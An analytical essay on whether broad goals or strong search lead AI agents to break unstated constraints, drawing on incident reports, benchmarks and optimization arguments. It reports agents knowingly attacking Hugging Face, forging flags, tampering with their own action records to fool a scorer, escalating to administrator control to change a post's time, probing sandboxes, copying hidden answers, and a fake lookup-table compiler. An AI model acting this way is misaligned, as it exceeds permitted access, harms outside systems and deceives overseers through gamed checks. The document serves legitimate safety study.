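Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined it anyway because they believed the board's research into cheating would be widely useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had also tried to keep the agents apart and off the internet, so part of the limit had some enforcement.

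The breach therefore fits the claim only loosely, because the agents knew the limit and ignored it. Forbidding the attack in writing beforehand might have achieved little, since the agents already understood that it was wrong. The case is closer to Bostrom's argument that a machine can know what people meant without having that as its goal.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could probably have submitted those flags and passed, because OpenAI had apparently not implemented any check on how an agent obtained its flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their records to see whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They spent much of the following days looking for ways to make a cheat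 look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

The agents believed in a check that did not exist, and this belief led them to cheat much more elaborately instead of deterring them. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Those that gave a reason said they meant to fool the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. Adding a constraint to the score, or appearing to add one, doesn't remove the incentive to break it if the system sees a chance to fake compliance.

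Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain as the pursuit of a high score. Several risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. Many of these agents had little budget left, or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had nothing to lose. OpenAI suspects that the cooperation carried over from training in which models benefited from working together through an official tool. If so, the attack depended on a habit of helping other agents as well as on each agent's search for a passing answer.

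The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their account of what the agents in the transcripts thought is therefore better evidence for the main pattern than for exact percentages.

### A post with the wrong time

A smaller case in OpenAI's report fits the claim better. During training, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of a particular date and hour, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored the computer it was working on, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time.

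The task concerned one post and one value. The instruction specified a result but did not mention permissions, so the limit was unstated, although the agent may still have recognized it. If the interface had included a time setting, the agent would probably have used it, and nobody would have had reason to notice the missing rule. The limit began to matter once this ordinary solution was unavailable, even though the goal was the same and just as narrow.

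The agent earned a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. Other training tasks went wrong in a similar way. In May 2026 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on linked files it could not reach. After reasoning for a long time, it tried and failed to get around the restrictions on its network access. OpenAI says it repairs defective tasks when it finds them but can't guarantee that every problem in such large training runs has an intended solution.

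OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the breach and found that agents had probed their surroundings outside the permitted bounds more and more often as training went on. In another task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden software library found a way to read the original and copied it, and again received a reward. The outside investigators did not examine training, so OpenAI is the only source for these findings. They suggest that the agents had practice looking for unintended routes before ExploitGym, and that the long search during the evaluation was not the only cause of the breach. The test setup also mattered, since in a later evaluation the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual prompt and surrounding software.

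Until recently, most evidence of this kind came from artificial tests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They called reward hacking "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength of the evidence, not of probability. Only two of the studies were relevant to it, the rates were low, and neither study confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. The Hugging Face breach partly addresses these limitations, because nobody staged it and the agents compromised a real company's systems. But it happened during a test in which product safeguards were off and some tasks were impossible.

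### How much cheating changes a measurement

METR had also tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, on its own software tasks. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted attempts to cheat. The estimate was about 11 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. When METR discarded those attempts, it got 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

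After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its informative long tasks, presumably because the model had tried to cheat in every run. The cheating was thus again on the more demanding problems. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. Exploiting a bug may break an unstated limit, since the task's author may never have thought of the bug, but a disallowed strategy breaks a limit that the author stated and failed to enforce. The overall rate combines the two, so it doesn't measure how often the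 model broke unstated limits.

The record cheating rate also does not follow simply from greater ability. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how much a model cheats. Differences in training are another obvious possible explanation for the higher rate.

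### Looking for answers that are not there

*Coding or Cheating?* makes the case for training directly. Its author gave eight models 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system, with three runs per task. The official fix for each task was on the internet, but the author blocked network access and removed all later versions from the project's history, so nothing the agents could reach contained the fix.

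Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. The models searched the project's history for later changes, then its internal storage for deleted ones, and finally the whole disk for a newer copy of the software or the hidden tests. They did this most often on the hardest tasks. Seven of the eight models looked for the answer when asked to fix a fault in how a compiler records debugging information, the task with the most varied rewards among those with a published figure. Only two did so for a simple change to a text editor's settings, and none did for correcting a malformed email address.

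The author ranked tasks by difficulty using how much rewards varied between repeated runs, which picks out problems that models sometimes solve. Rewards would hardly vary on a task that no model could solve, so the ranking can't be extended to impossible tasks like those in ExploitGym.

It is also less clear than in the other cases that the models were breaking a limit. The prompt asked them to act as coding agents and reason step by step, and the paper describes no instruction against searching for the official fix. The author decided afterwards that an ordinary look through the full project history was honest work and that searching its deleted contents was cheating. A human engineer stuck on a real fault might sensibly check whether someone had already fixed it. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the files. That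 shows it recognized a test, but not that it thought the search was off limits.

The paper argues that this behaviour is a learned shortcut, not a sign of intelligence. On this view, the models trained on similar tasks in which the answer had leaked into the project's files, found that looking for it worked, and kept the habit. Several details support this. Different models used similar sequences of commands, and they kept looking in an environment where the search could not succeed. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline on the same tasks, showed almost none of this behaviour, so a hard problem doesn't lead every strong model to search for the answer. Its one recorded search checked which packages were installed while it was repairing a build system, which the paper regards as ordinary engineering.

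But the study involved no model training, did not examine how developers had trained the models, and did not include the GPT and Qwen families. The commands could also be similar because a project has a limited number of places to look. And something still has to trigger a learned shortcut. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that an official fix for a video decoder existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it checked the project for later versions, found none, and worked out a fix from the code itself. Training may have taught the model to look for the answer first, but the model could also do the task without finding it.

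## Whether search power matters more than the breadth of the goal

The agent that took control of a computer to change the time on a single post had a very narrow goal. Cases like this show that a narrow goal doesn't guarantee safety, but they leave open whether breadth matters, because nobody gave the same agents broad goals and compared the results. Breadth might still have more influence than search power on when an unstated constraint starts to matter.

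### Breadth, difficulty, duration and action space

Broad tasks are often harder than narrow ones, and people tend to allow more time and access for them, so it is easy to mistake the effects of difficulty, time or access for an effect of breadth.

Difficulty is how rarely an honest attempt succeeds. A goal can be narrow and extremely hard, like factoring one 600-digit number, or broad and easy, like sending every customer a birthday card. Duration is how long the system works. Watching one door for a year is a narrow goal with a long duration. The *action space* is everything the system can do while it works. Two schedulers can have the same goal but different action spaces. If one picks a van's speed from a menu and the other sets it from an administrator account, the second could also rewrite the delivery records.

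The time-setting task had a narrow goal, but the agent could reach the whole machine, so its action space was wide. The task was also as hard as possible, because the site's interface offered no honest way to succeed.

A narrow task is also different from a narrow score. A manager who scores only one thing to keep a system's task small gives the system more to sacrifice, because in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the robot can trade away any attribute missing from the score. Adding pedestrian safety to the van's score would broaden the score without enlarging the van's task.

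### How much optimization is dangerous

People often say that strong optimization of a misspecified goal is dangerous. This could mean that each misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimization, or that there is one level at which all of them are dangerous. Suppose the first goal on an endless list becomes dangerous when an optimizer searches 10 plans, the next at 100, the next at 1,000 and so on. Every goal then has a dangerous level, but at any level we pick, most goals on the list are still safe. If the list were finite and more search never made a goal safe again, all the goals would be dangerous at the highest threshold, though we might never be able to build a system that searches that many plans.

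In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) discuss an extreme claim of the first kind, the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They call it the weak version because it describes only the limit, whereas a quantitative version would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause harm and how that amount depends on the goal. We would need such an estimate to know whether a goal ten times as broad fails under a tenth as much optimization.

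The argument they examine for the weak version depends on the actions available to the agent, not on the breadth of its goal. People can't specify their values perfectly. An agent with a misspecified goal gains by disrupting its surroundings, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources, and enough disruption would kill everyone. Restrictions would fail too, since a powerful agent could act through people, build tools or copies of itself, attack the restrictions directly, or do something nobody foresaw. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that can only choose among ten speeds, because that agent can't dismantle anything.

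Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a theoretical model must include such features to be informative about the argument, and that including them may make the model too complex to analyse. The van example lacks most of these features, so it can illustrate how a constraint becomes binding but is not evidence about extinction.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* comes closer to a quantitative version. It derives the minimum number of bits of information about people's preferences that a score must contain before a perfectly informed maximizer is safe. This minimum is D/a. Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome with the highest average. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first lands heads with probability equal to the lowest performance that counts as safe, and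 the second with probability slightly above the performance expected from optimizing a goal unrelated to what people want.

If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The score then needs at least 4.7 bits if the most attainable outcome is within reach half the time, and at least 2.3 million bits if no outcome is within reach more than one time in a million. An outcome in this model is a full record of what the agent will observe. In a small closed task the agent can reach most outcomes, but in an open world almost any particular outcome is out of reach, because it also depends on the weather, the customers and everything else. Designers must therefore specify more when more of the world is involved, which is a kind of breadth.

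This result can't be used to compare breadth with search power, because it describes an agent that already knows its environment and maximizes perfectly. A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law in the paper, varies the strength of optimization by penalizing the agent for moving away from the policies that do best without any information. Under a mild condition, for any information budget, however small, optimizing some score to some level does better than those policies. The theorem doesn't identify that level or relate it to breadth.

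The information bound also depends on the strong assumption that learning one outcome's value reveals nothing about any other's. The paper relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, so that a becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. It argues that a would still be tiny, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. But a group such as "the parcels arrive and little else changes" contains something attainable in almost any environment. If designers can define groups like that, a is close to 1 and the minimum falls to a few bits. Such groups are surely easier to define for one van than for an economy, which is some reason to think a narrow goal helps.

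### Goals with a built-in limit

Bostrom's doubts about narrow goals concern *infrastructure profusion*, his term for an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. One example in *Superintelligence 12* is an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Its goal is to answer a single yes-or-no question. Bostrom's AI that never stops checking its ten paperclips has an even smaller task.

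The checking is endless only if checks carry no penalty. Suppose an agent has made its ten paperclips and there is a one in 1,000 chance that it has miscounted. It scores 1 for success, and each check halves the chance of an undetected mistake. The first check raises the expected score by 0.0005, the second by 0.00025, and so on, so a maximizer never stops. But if the designer subtracts a millionth of a point for each check, the tenth check would add slightly less than the penalty, and the agent stops after nine. If a more capable agent reduced the penalty per check to a thousandth of that, it would still stop, after nineteen checks.

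In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) uses trade-offs like this as part of a general argument that strong optimization can reduce risk. Optimizing a system for one task removes whatever doesn't serve that task. A competitive racing car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation system won't plan a vehicle's route, because that ability would use capacity that translation needs.

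The same pressure could prevent dangerous plans that nobody thought to forbid. Forming a bizarre plan with many side effects takes knowledge and reasoning beyond what the task needs. If the developer penalizes computation during development, optimization will tend to remove the ability to form such plans. The penalty need not match the market price of computing, so developers can set it as high as safety requires. Drexler expects this effect when a task's objectives are limited in space, time and scope, and when the score penalizes both resource use and unintended effects. He considers these conditions natural for AI services, which people build to do particular jobs.

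Penalizing resource use works well against Bostrom's endless checking, which uses a lot of resources. It does nothing to prevent violations that use few. A van that drives on the pavement saves time and fuel, so a larger penalty on fuel use makes that plan more attractive. The other penalty, on unintended effects, would cover driving on the pavement, but only if the designer can say which effects matter, and nobody thought to mention this one. Drexler suggests a model that learns to predict human approval from large collections of opinions. That would cover far more than a hand-written list, though a strong optimizer could also search for plans that the model wrongly approves.

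Developers have also departed from the practice he describes, and now often train one general model and then give it thousands of different narrow tasks. The agent that had to set the time on one post already knew how browsers and administrator rights work, because its developers had trained it for more than that task.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* defends a similar position for recent models. It accepts that systems persistently pursuing unbounded goals would favour gathering resources and preserving themselves, and might get around constraints. But it argues that high capability doesn't require such goals, which depend on how people design systems and structure tasks. Developers optimize models for performance on tasks, and a model's own survival isn't part of the training objective. This argument answers infrastructure profusion well but is weaker against shortcuts, since a system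 can take one during a single task without a persistent goal.

### When the answer itself is the danger

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the danger comes from the search for very good answers. Its example is an imaginary text-prediction model with no wants, no memory between answers and only about ten seconds of coherent thought. A user asks the model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

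The essay describes what could happen if the user ran this program. Some copies of the model detect that the work is badly coordinated and write programs to keep time, store results and recover from errors. The copies eventually form a powerful agent, although nobody built one. The model never had the goal of becoming one and wrote the program only because it was a good answer.

Anyone who hopes to make a system safe by limiting its character faces a serious problem. Even if the system has no wants, memory or ability to act, a good answer from it may be a design for something that has all three. A narrow question doesn't rule that out, because the answer can be much larger than the question.

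The story is less clearly about search power than the title suggests. The request has a deadline but no limit on quantity, and if the user had asked for 500 paperclips, the first answer would have been enough. In the main version of the story, the user never runs the program, so the harm depends on giving the answer access to a computer. The essay also assumes that the program works. Its discussion of human history mentions both the breadth of the goal and the strength of the optimization: "when you optimize wide enough things hard enough, things break."

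A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that the essay treats agency and optimization power as independent when, on any reasonable definition, they are not. If this is right, limiting a system's agency also limits how hard it can optimize, and the precautions in the story would do more good than the essay suggests.

### Multiplying breadth by search

A simple calculation compares the effects of breadth and search. If a task has k unstated constraints and a plan breaks each one with probability p, independently of the others, the plan keeps them all with probability (1 − p)^k. If every plan that breaks a constraint also scores higher than every plan that keeps them all, best-of-n chooses a violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(nk), which is about n·k·p when the risk is small. For a given p, this probability depends only on the product of n and k, so doubling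 the breadth has exactly the same effect as doubling the search. The table uses p = 0.000001.

| Unstated constraints, k | Plans drawn, n | Chance of choosing a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |

Neither factor matters more in this model, but search power is more likely than breadth to rise a thousandfold without anyone reviewing what the goal leaves out. A firm can raise n from 10 to 100,000 by editing one setting, and its managers may not notice any difference in the job. The number of constraints grows only when somebody hands over a bigger job, and people are more likely to think before doing that.

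However, the number of constraints can grow faster than the size of the task. If every pair of components must fit together, 10 components give 45 constraints and 100 give 4,950, so making the task ten times larger adds as much risk as making the search 110 times larger. But a plan for a whole depot takes more computation than a plan for one van. If it takes ten times as much and the total computation is fixed, n falls by a factor of ten, which cancels a tenfold increase in k. And k should include only constraints that a plan can break to score higher.

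When a search stops at the first plan to pass a test, its budget doesn't affect the share of accepted plans that break a constraint. With k constraints, that share is about kp/(kp + s), where s is the chance that a plan passes honestly and p is now the chance that it passes by breaking one particular constraint. Broadening the goal by multiplying k therefore raises the share as much as dividing s by the same factor. With p = 0.0001 and s = 0.1, the share is 0.1% for one constraint. It rises to 9% if the task has 100 such constraints, or if honest success becomes 100 times rarer.

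Breadth may also make honest success rarer. Suppose a task has several parts, and an honest attempt gets each part right with probability 0.9. Suppose there are also two kinds of shortcut. One bypasses the whole task and turns up in one attempt in 10,000, however many parts there are. The other replaces a single part, with the same probability for each part, and the system still has to do the rest.

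| Parts | Attempts that succeed honestly | Accepted results that bypass the whole task | Accepted results with a shortcut in at least one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 79% | 1.1% |

Each of the last two columns assumes that only one kind of shortcut exists. Bypassing the whole task becomes dominant as parts are added, because each part makes honest success rarer while the shortcut stays equally easy. Shortcuts in single parts increase only in proportion to the size of the task. The effect of breadth therefore depends heavily on whether a solution can score well without doing the parts.

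### What happened as coding tasks grew

*SpecBench* measures the gap between proxy and real scores across tasks of different sizes. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference version of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system of about 110,000 lines. Each agent receives a written specification and visible tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests check the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test needs both in one query. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus that on the hidden tests.

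The specification requires the combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. The benchmark is therefore about requirements that people stated but left out of the score, which are slightly different from requirements that nobody mentioned.

Agents came close to full marks on the visible tests on almost all tasks. But the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Program length still leaves most of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.21).

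This trend suggests that breadth matters, but sparser testing may also have contributed to it. *SpecBench* attributes the trend to the connections between features, which multiply faster than the features themselves. But tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average, and tasks over 25,000 lines had 54, although their reference programs were about nine times as long. The score therefore checked a much smaller share of each large program. If the designers had written tests in proportion to length, the gap might have grown more slowly.

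Length also mixes breadth with difficulty. A C compiler has more components than a JSON parser, and they are harder to write and depend on each other more. An agent that could write each feature of the compiler but couldn't make them work together would have a large gap without exploiting anything.

Manual inspection suggests that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, gaps between visible and hidden test scores arose because an agent wrote each feature as a separate piece of code that could not share information with the others. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, as we would expect if many gaps come from lack of skill.

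One experiment helps show whether the agent lacked skill or incentive. The researchers added visible tests that combined features, so the score now rewarded what it had previously omitted. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked an incentive. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The researchers think those combinations were difficult to implement.

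A gap between visible and hidden test scores can appear even when nobody is exploiting a score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. It later scored 97.8% on the benchmark's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite that guided the compiler's development had no tests for rejecting invalid programs.

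*SpecBench* also varied search. An outer program repeatedly asked the coding agent for improvements and used the visible tests to compare versions. More steps did not remove the gap. For two of the three agent systems, Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap rose late in the run, and the largest gaps often grew. Changing the search method had no consistent effect. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points under all three methods. OpenCode, the third system, had its largest gap under the method that gave Codex its best hidden score.

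In one compiler run, though, search clearly made the result worse. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it for its higher visible score. It bypassed the whole task and was less than half as long as the real compiler, so a penalty for program size, of the kind Drexler favours, would have increased its advantage.

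An appendix to *SpecBench* reports an earlier study by the same team, which kept the tasks narrow and let the search continue for up to 100 steps. In 43 of the tasks, an agent had to speed up one GPU kernel, a small program that does a calculation on a graphics chip. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran alone, but the real objective was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

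That is fairly direct evidence that search can matter while breadth stays small and fixed. But a growing gap doesn't necessarily mean that a smaller share of the improvements were genuine. If three-quarters of the visible improvements are worthless throughout, and the share of kernels with a visible improvement rises from 35% to 77%, the gap still rises from 26 points to 58, because the agent has found more improvements of both kinds. The study also counted any visible speed-up without a real one as reward hacking. Some of these could be legitimate improvements to a kernel that takes up too little of the training time to make a measurable difference.

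Results also varied between narrow domains. Across all the models and settings in that study, visible gains came without real gains in 73.8% of the kernel results but only 46.8% of results on a set of ten algorithm problems, although the search loop was the same. The visible score for the algorithm problems was probably a closer proxy, because it included some test cases of the same kind as the real score. Evidently, the quality of the score can make a large difference even when the breadth of the goal and the search stay the same.

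### Varying breadth and search separately

To compare the two factors, an experiment would have to change each while holding the other constant. Researchers could build tasks from similar modules and use the number of modules as the measure of breadth. As they added modules, they would have to make each one easier to keep the whole task equally difficult. If an honest attempt has a 90% chance of getting each of 10 modules right, it has about a 35% chance of completing the task. With 50 modules, it would need about a 98% chance on each to have the same chance of completing the task.

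They would then run the same model on every task at several search budgets, with the same permissions and time limit. They would need a separate hidden check for each omitted constraint, to distinguish violations from ordinary failures. A second set of runs should include the constraints in the score. If an agent keeps a constraint when doing so raises its score, lack of skill can't explain why it broke that constraint in the first set.

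Such a study would need many runs, because violations may be rare. At the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate takes more than 2,000 runs for each combination of goal breadth and search power. The study would also have to test pass/fail scores and graded scores separately, since search should affect them differently.

Neither of the closest experiments meets these requirements. Helff and colleagues varied reasoning effort and puzzle complexity and could reliably identify shortcuts, but a more complex puzzle is not the same as a broader goal. *SpecBench* varied task size and search steps but did not report how the effect of one depends on the other.

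The team tracked the gap at each step of its roughly 2,000 runs, so it could make a first attempt by plotting that growth separately for small and large programs. If n·k·p is roughly right, ten times as many steps should multiply the rate of deliberate exploits by about the same factor in both groups, as long as exploits remain rare. A larger factor for the large programs would mean that breadth makes extra search more dangerous than simple multiplication predicts.

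## Whether more capable systems respect unstated norms better

In the calculations so far, a stronger search draws more plans from the same planner, whose knowledge of pavements stays fixed. Real systems improve differently, because the training that helps a language model find unusual plans also exposes it to a vast amount of text about how people behave and what they object to. A more capable system may therefore infer more of what people left unsaid, and its risk could fall even as its search gets stronger.

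### Knowing a norm, giving it weight and gaining by breaking it

A courier might drive along a pavement because they don't know the rule, don't care about it, or would lose their job if they were late again. Teaching them the rule helps only in the first case. The same distinction applies to a planning system, and a small extension of the best-of-n calculation shows how much it matters.

Let k be the chance that the planner recognizes a pavement plan as breaking a rule, and let w be the chance that it then drops the plan. Pavement plans survive at rate p(1 − kw), so best-of-n chooses one with probability of about n·p·(1 − kw) when the risk is small. Suppose a better planner searches ten times as many plans and recognizes 95% of the rule-breaking ones instead of 50%.

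| Chance of dropping a plan recognized as rule-breaking, w | Risk compared with the weaker planner |
|---|---|
| 100% | the same |
| 90% | 2.6 times as high |
| 50% | 7 times as high |
| 0% | 10 times as high |

The better understanding offsets the effect of stronger search only if the planner always acts on what it recognizes. If it acts on a recognized violation with probability w, even perfect recognition can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 1/(1 − w), which is ten when w is 90%. The formula also assumes that pavement plans score highest, and a large enough gain from breaking the rule might make the planner less likely to drop them.

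### Requests with unstated requirements

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) mainly tested whether models work out what a user has left unsaid. It gave 16 models 205 short requests on a simulated iPhone. The agent had up to 50 steps to inspect and change apps and settings, but it couldn't ask the user anything. One language model simulated the phone by following written rules hidden from the agent. Another compared the agent's actions and the phone's final state with a list of requirements, and the agent passed only if it met every one.

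In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Stereo sends different sound to each ear, so the agent should switch to mono. It should also centre the balance, which is set far to one side, and restart the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it. Across 11 models, 89% of attempts switched to mono, but only 11% also centred the balance.

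Other omissions could do more harm. When a user asked agents to archive old documents, 68% of the agents, across seven models, archived some that were awaiting legal review without checking their review status. When asked to export a youth team's roster for a tournament organizer, agents included the children's home addresses and their parents' phone numbers.

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, and the weakest, the small open model Gemma 3n E4B, passed 4.9%. Comparing models of the same generation suggests that capability helps.

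| Generation | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | standard, 33.7% | pro, 48.3% |
| Claude 4.5 | Sonnet, 28.3% | Opus, 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, 30.2% | Pro, 38.5% |
| Llama 4 | Scout, 11.2% | Maverick, 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B, 9.8% | 120B, 16.1% |

The margins of error overlap in four of the five pairs, but every difference is in the same direction. Newer models did not reliably beat older ones. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 scored 18.5%, GPT-5 scored 44.9%, GPT-5.1 scored 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 scored 33.7%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that this ability may depend more on what developers emphasize in training than on general capability.

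The benchmark includes a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The best model's score of 48.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often it would respect people's unstated wishes in daily use. The benchmark may also understate the advantage of strong models, because it excludes scenarios that every leading model passed but weaker models might have failed.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found no clear effect from raising the reasoning budget of six models. Pass rates changed by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points, well within the margins of error. But in Helff and colleagues' logic puzzles, more reasoning led gpt-5-mini to take more shortcuts. If both results hold more widely, raising a model's reasoning effort increases n without much improving k, so the objection would apply to better models but not to the same model reasoning for longer.

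The failures don't look much like extreme optimization. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met some requirements but not others, and found that agents often acted without checking the situation first. In one case, a user wanted captions for a lecture, and most agents turned them on for the iPhone. A single query would have shown that the phone was playing through an Apple TV in the lecture room, which had its own caption settings. These agents needed to search more, but for facts about the situation rather than for higher-scoring plans.

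Most of the scenarios also gave the agent no reason to break the unstated requirement. For example, leaving the audio balance off-centre doesn't make it easier to share AirPods. Clearing storage is an exception, because an agent can free more space by ignoring which files matter. So the benchmark mostly measures k, and a high score would not show that a model follows a norm when breaking it would help with the task.

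### Whether errors are consistent or scattered

A different challenge to the claim concerns the kind of mistakes that capable models make. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

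error = bias² + variance

The *bias* is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and the *variance* is how much its answers differ from each other. The model's *incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error as the average squared distance from the correct answer. (Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on KL divergence, but they got similar results with this one.)

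| The model's answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, the others 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. On all tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty explains part of this, because models spend longer on hard questions. But when Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was about as accurate but more incoherent.

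Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. So the finding about long reasoning doesn't mean that turning up the effort setting makes a model more erratic.

As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models got closer to that point, and bias shrank faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

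If failures came mostly from variance, that would be evidence against the view that the system is pushing towards an extreme. A strong search for the highest score should reach nearly the same result each time, just as every van scheduler with enough steps chooses 90 km/h. Scattered failures are more like industrial accidents, a comparison Hägele and colleagues make. Asking the model again would often fix them.

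But the tasks Hägele and colleagues used had correct answers, and they believe the models' training objectives for these tasks were not meaningfully misspecified. They further divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They expect variance and the first kind of bias to shrink as models improve, and they worry that a badly specified objective would then account for most of the error. Leaving out a constraint is one way to specify an objective badly, so the study hardly tests the claim about unstated constraints. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make research on reward hacking and misspecified goals more important.

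An agent can also vary widely between attempts and still optimize strongly within each one. An agent that cheats in one run out of ten and works honestly in the rest has an incoherence of 90% by the calculation in the last row of the table. In the run where it cheats, it may still pursue the score single-mindedly for hours.

Selection can also turn variance into bias. Suppose a planner proposes driving on the pavement once in 10,000 draws and otherwise makes the same lawful plan, so that 99.99% of its error is variance. If the pavement plan scores highest, a system that picks the best of 100,000 draws will choose it 99.995% of the time, and almost all of the error will be bias. Averaging the attempts would instead dilute a rare bad answer. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and bias stayed the same.

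### Learned values and generated faces

A model trained on human writing and human judgments may learn many constraints that its instructions don't state. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues that such learned approximations to human values may be close enough. Yudkowsky had warned that leaving a single component out of a description of human values could ruin the result. For example, a future designed without regard for boredom might repeat one excellent moment forever.

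Grace replies that this shows only that leaving out a whole component of human values ruins the result, and that learned systems rarely make that kind of mistake. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, which would make the face look badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Grace looked at faces from one such generator and found that nearly all of them were anatomically normal. Similarly, someone listing human values from memory could forget boredom, but a system that learned from enough examples probably wouldn't.

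Grace doesn't think an AI's values have to match anyone's perfectly, since people's values also differ from each other. In her view, the outcome depends on whether training can make the error small enough for people to tolerate. She concedes that training might instead produce a system that only pretends to have the values its developers wanted, and whose real values could be almost anything.

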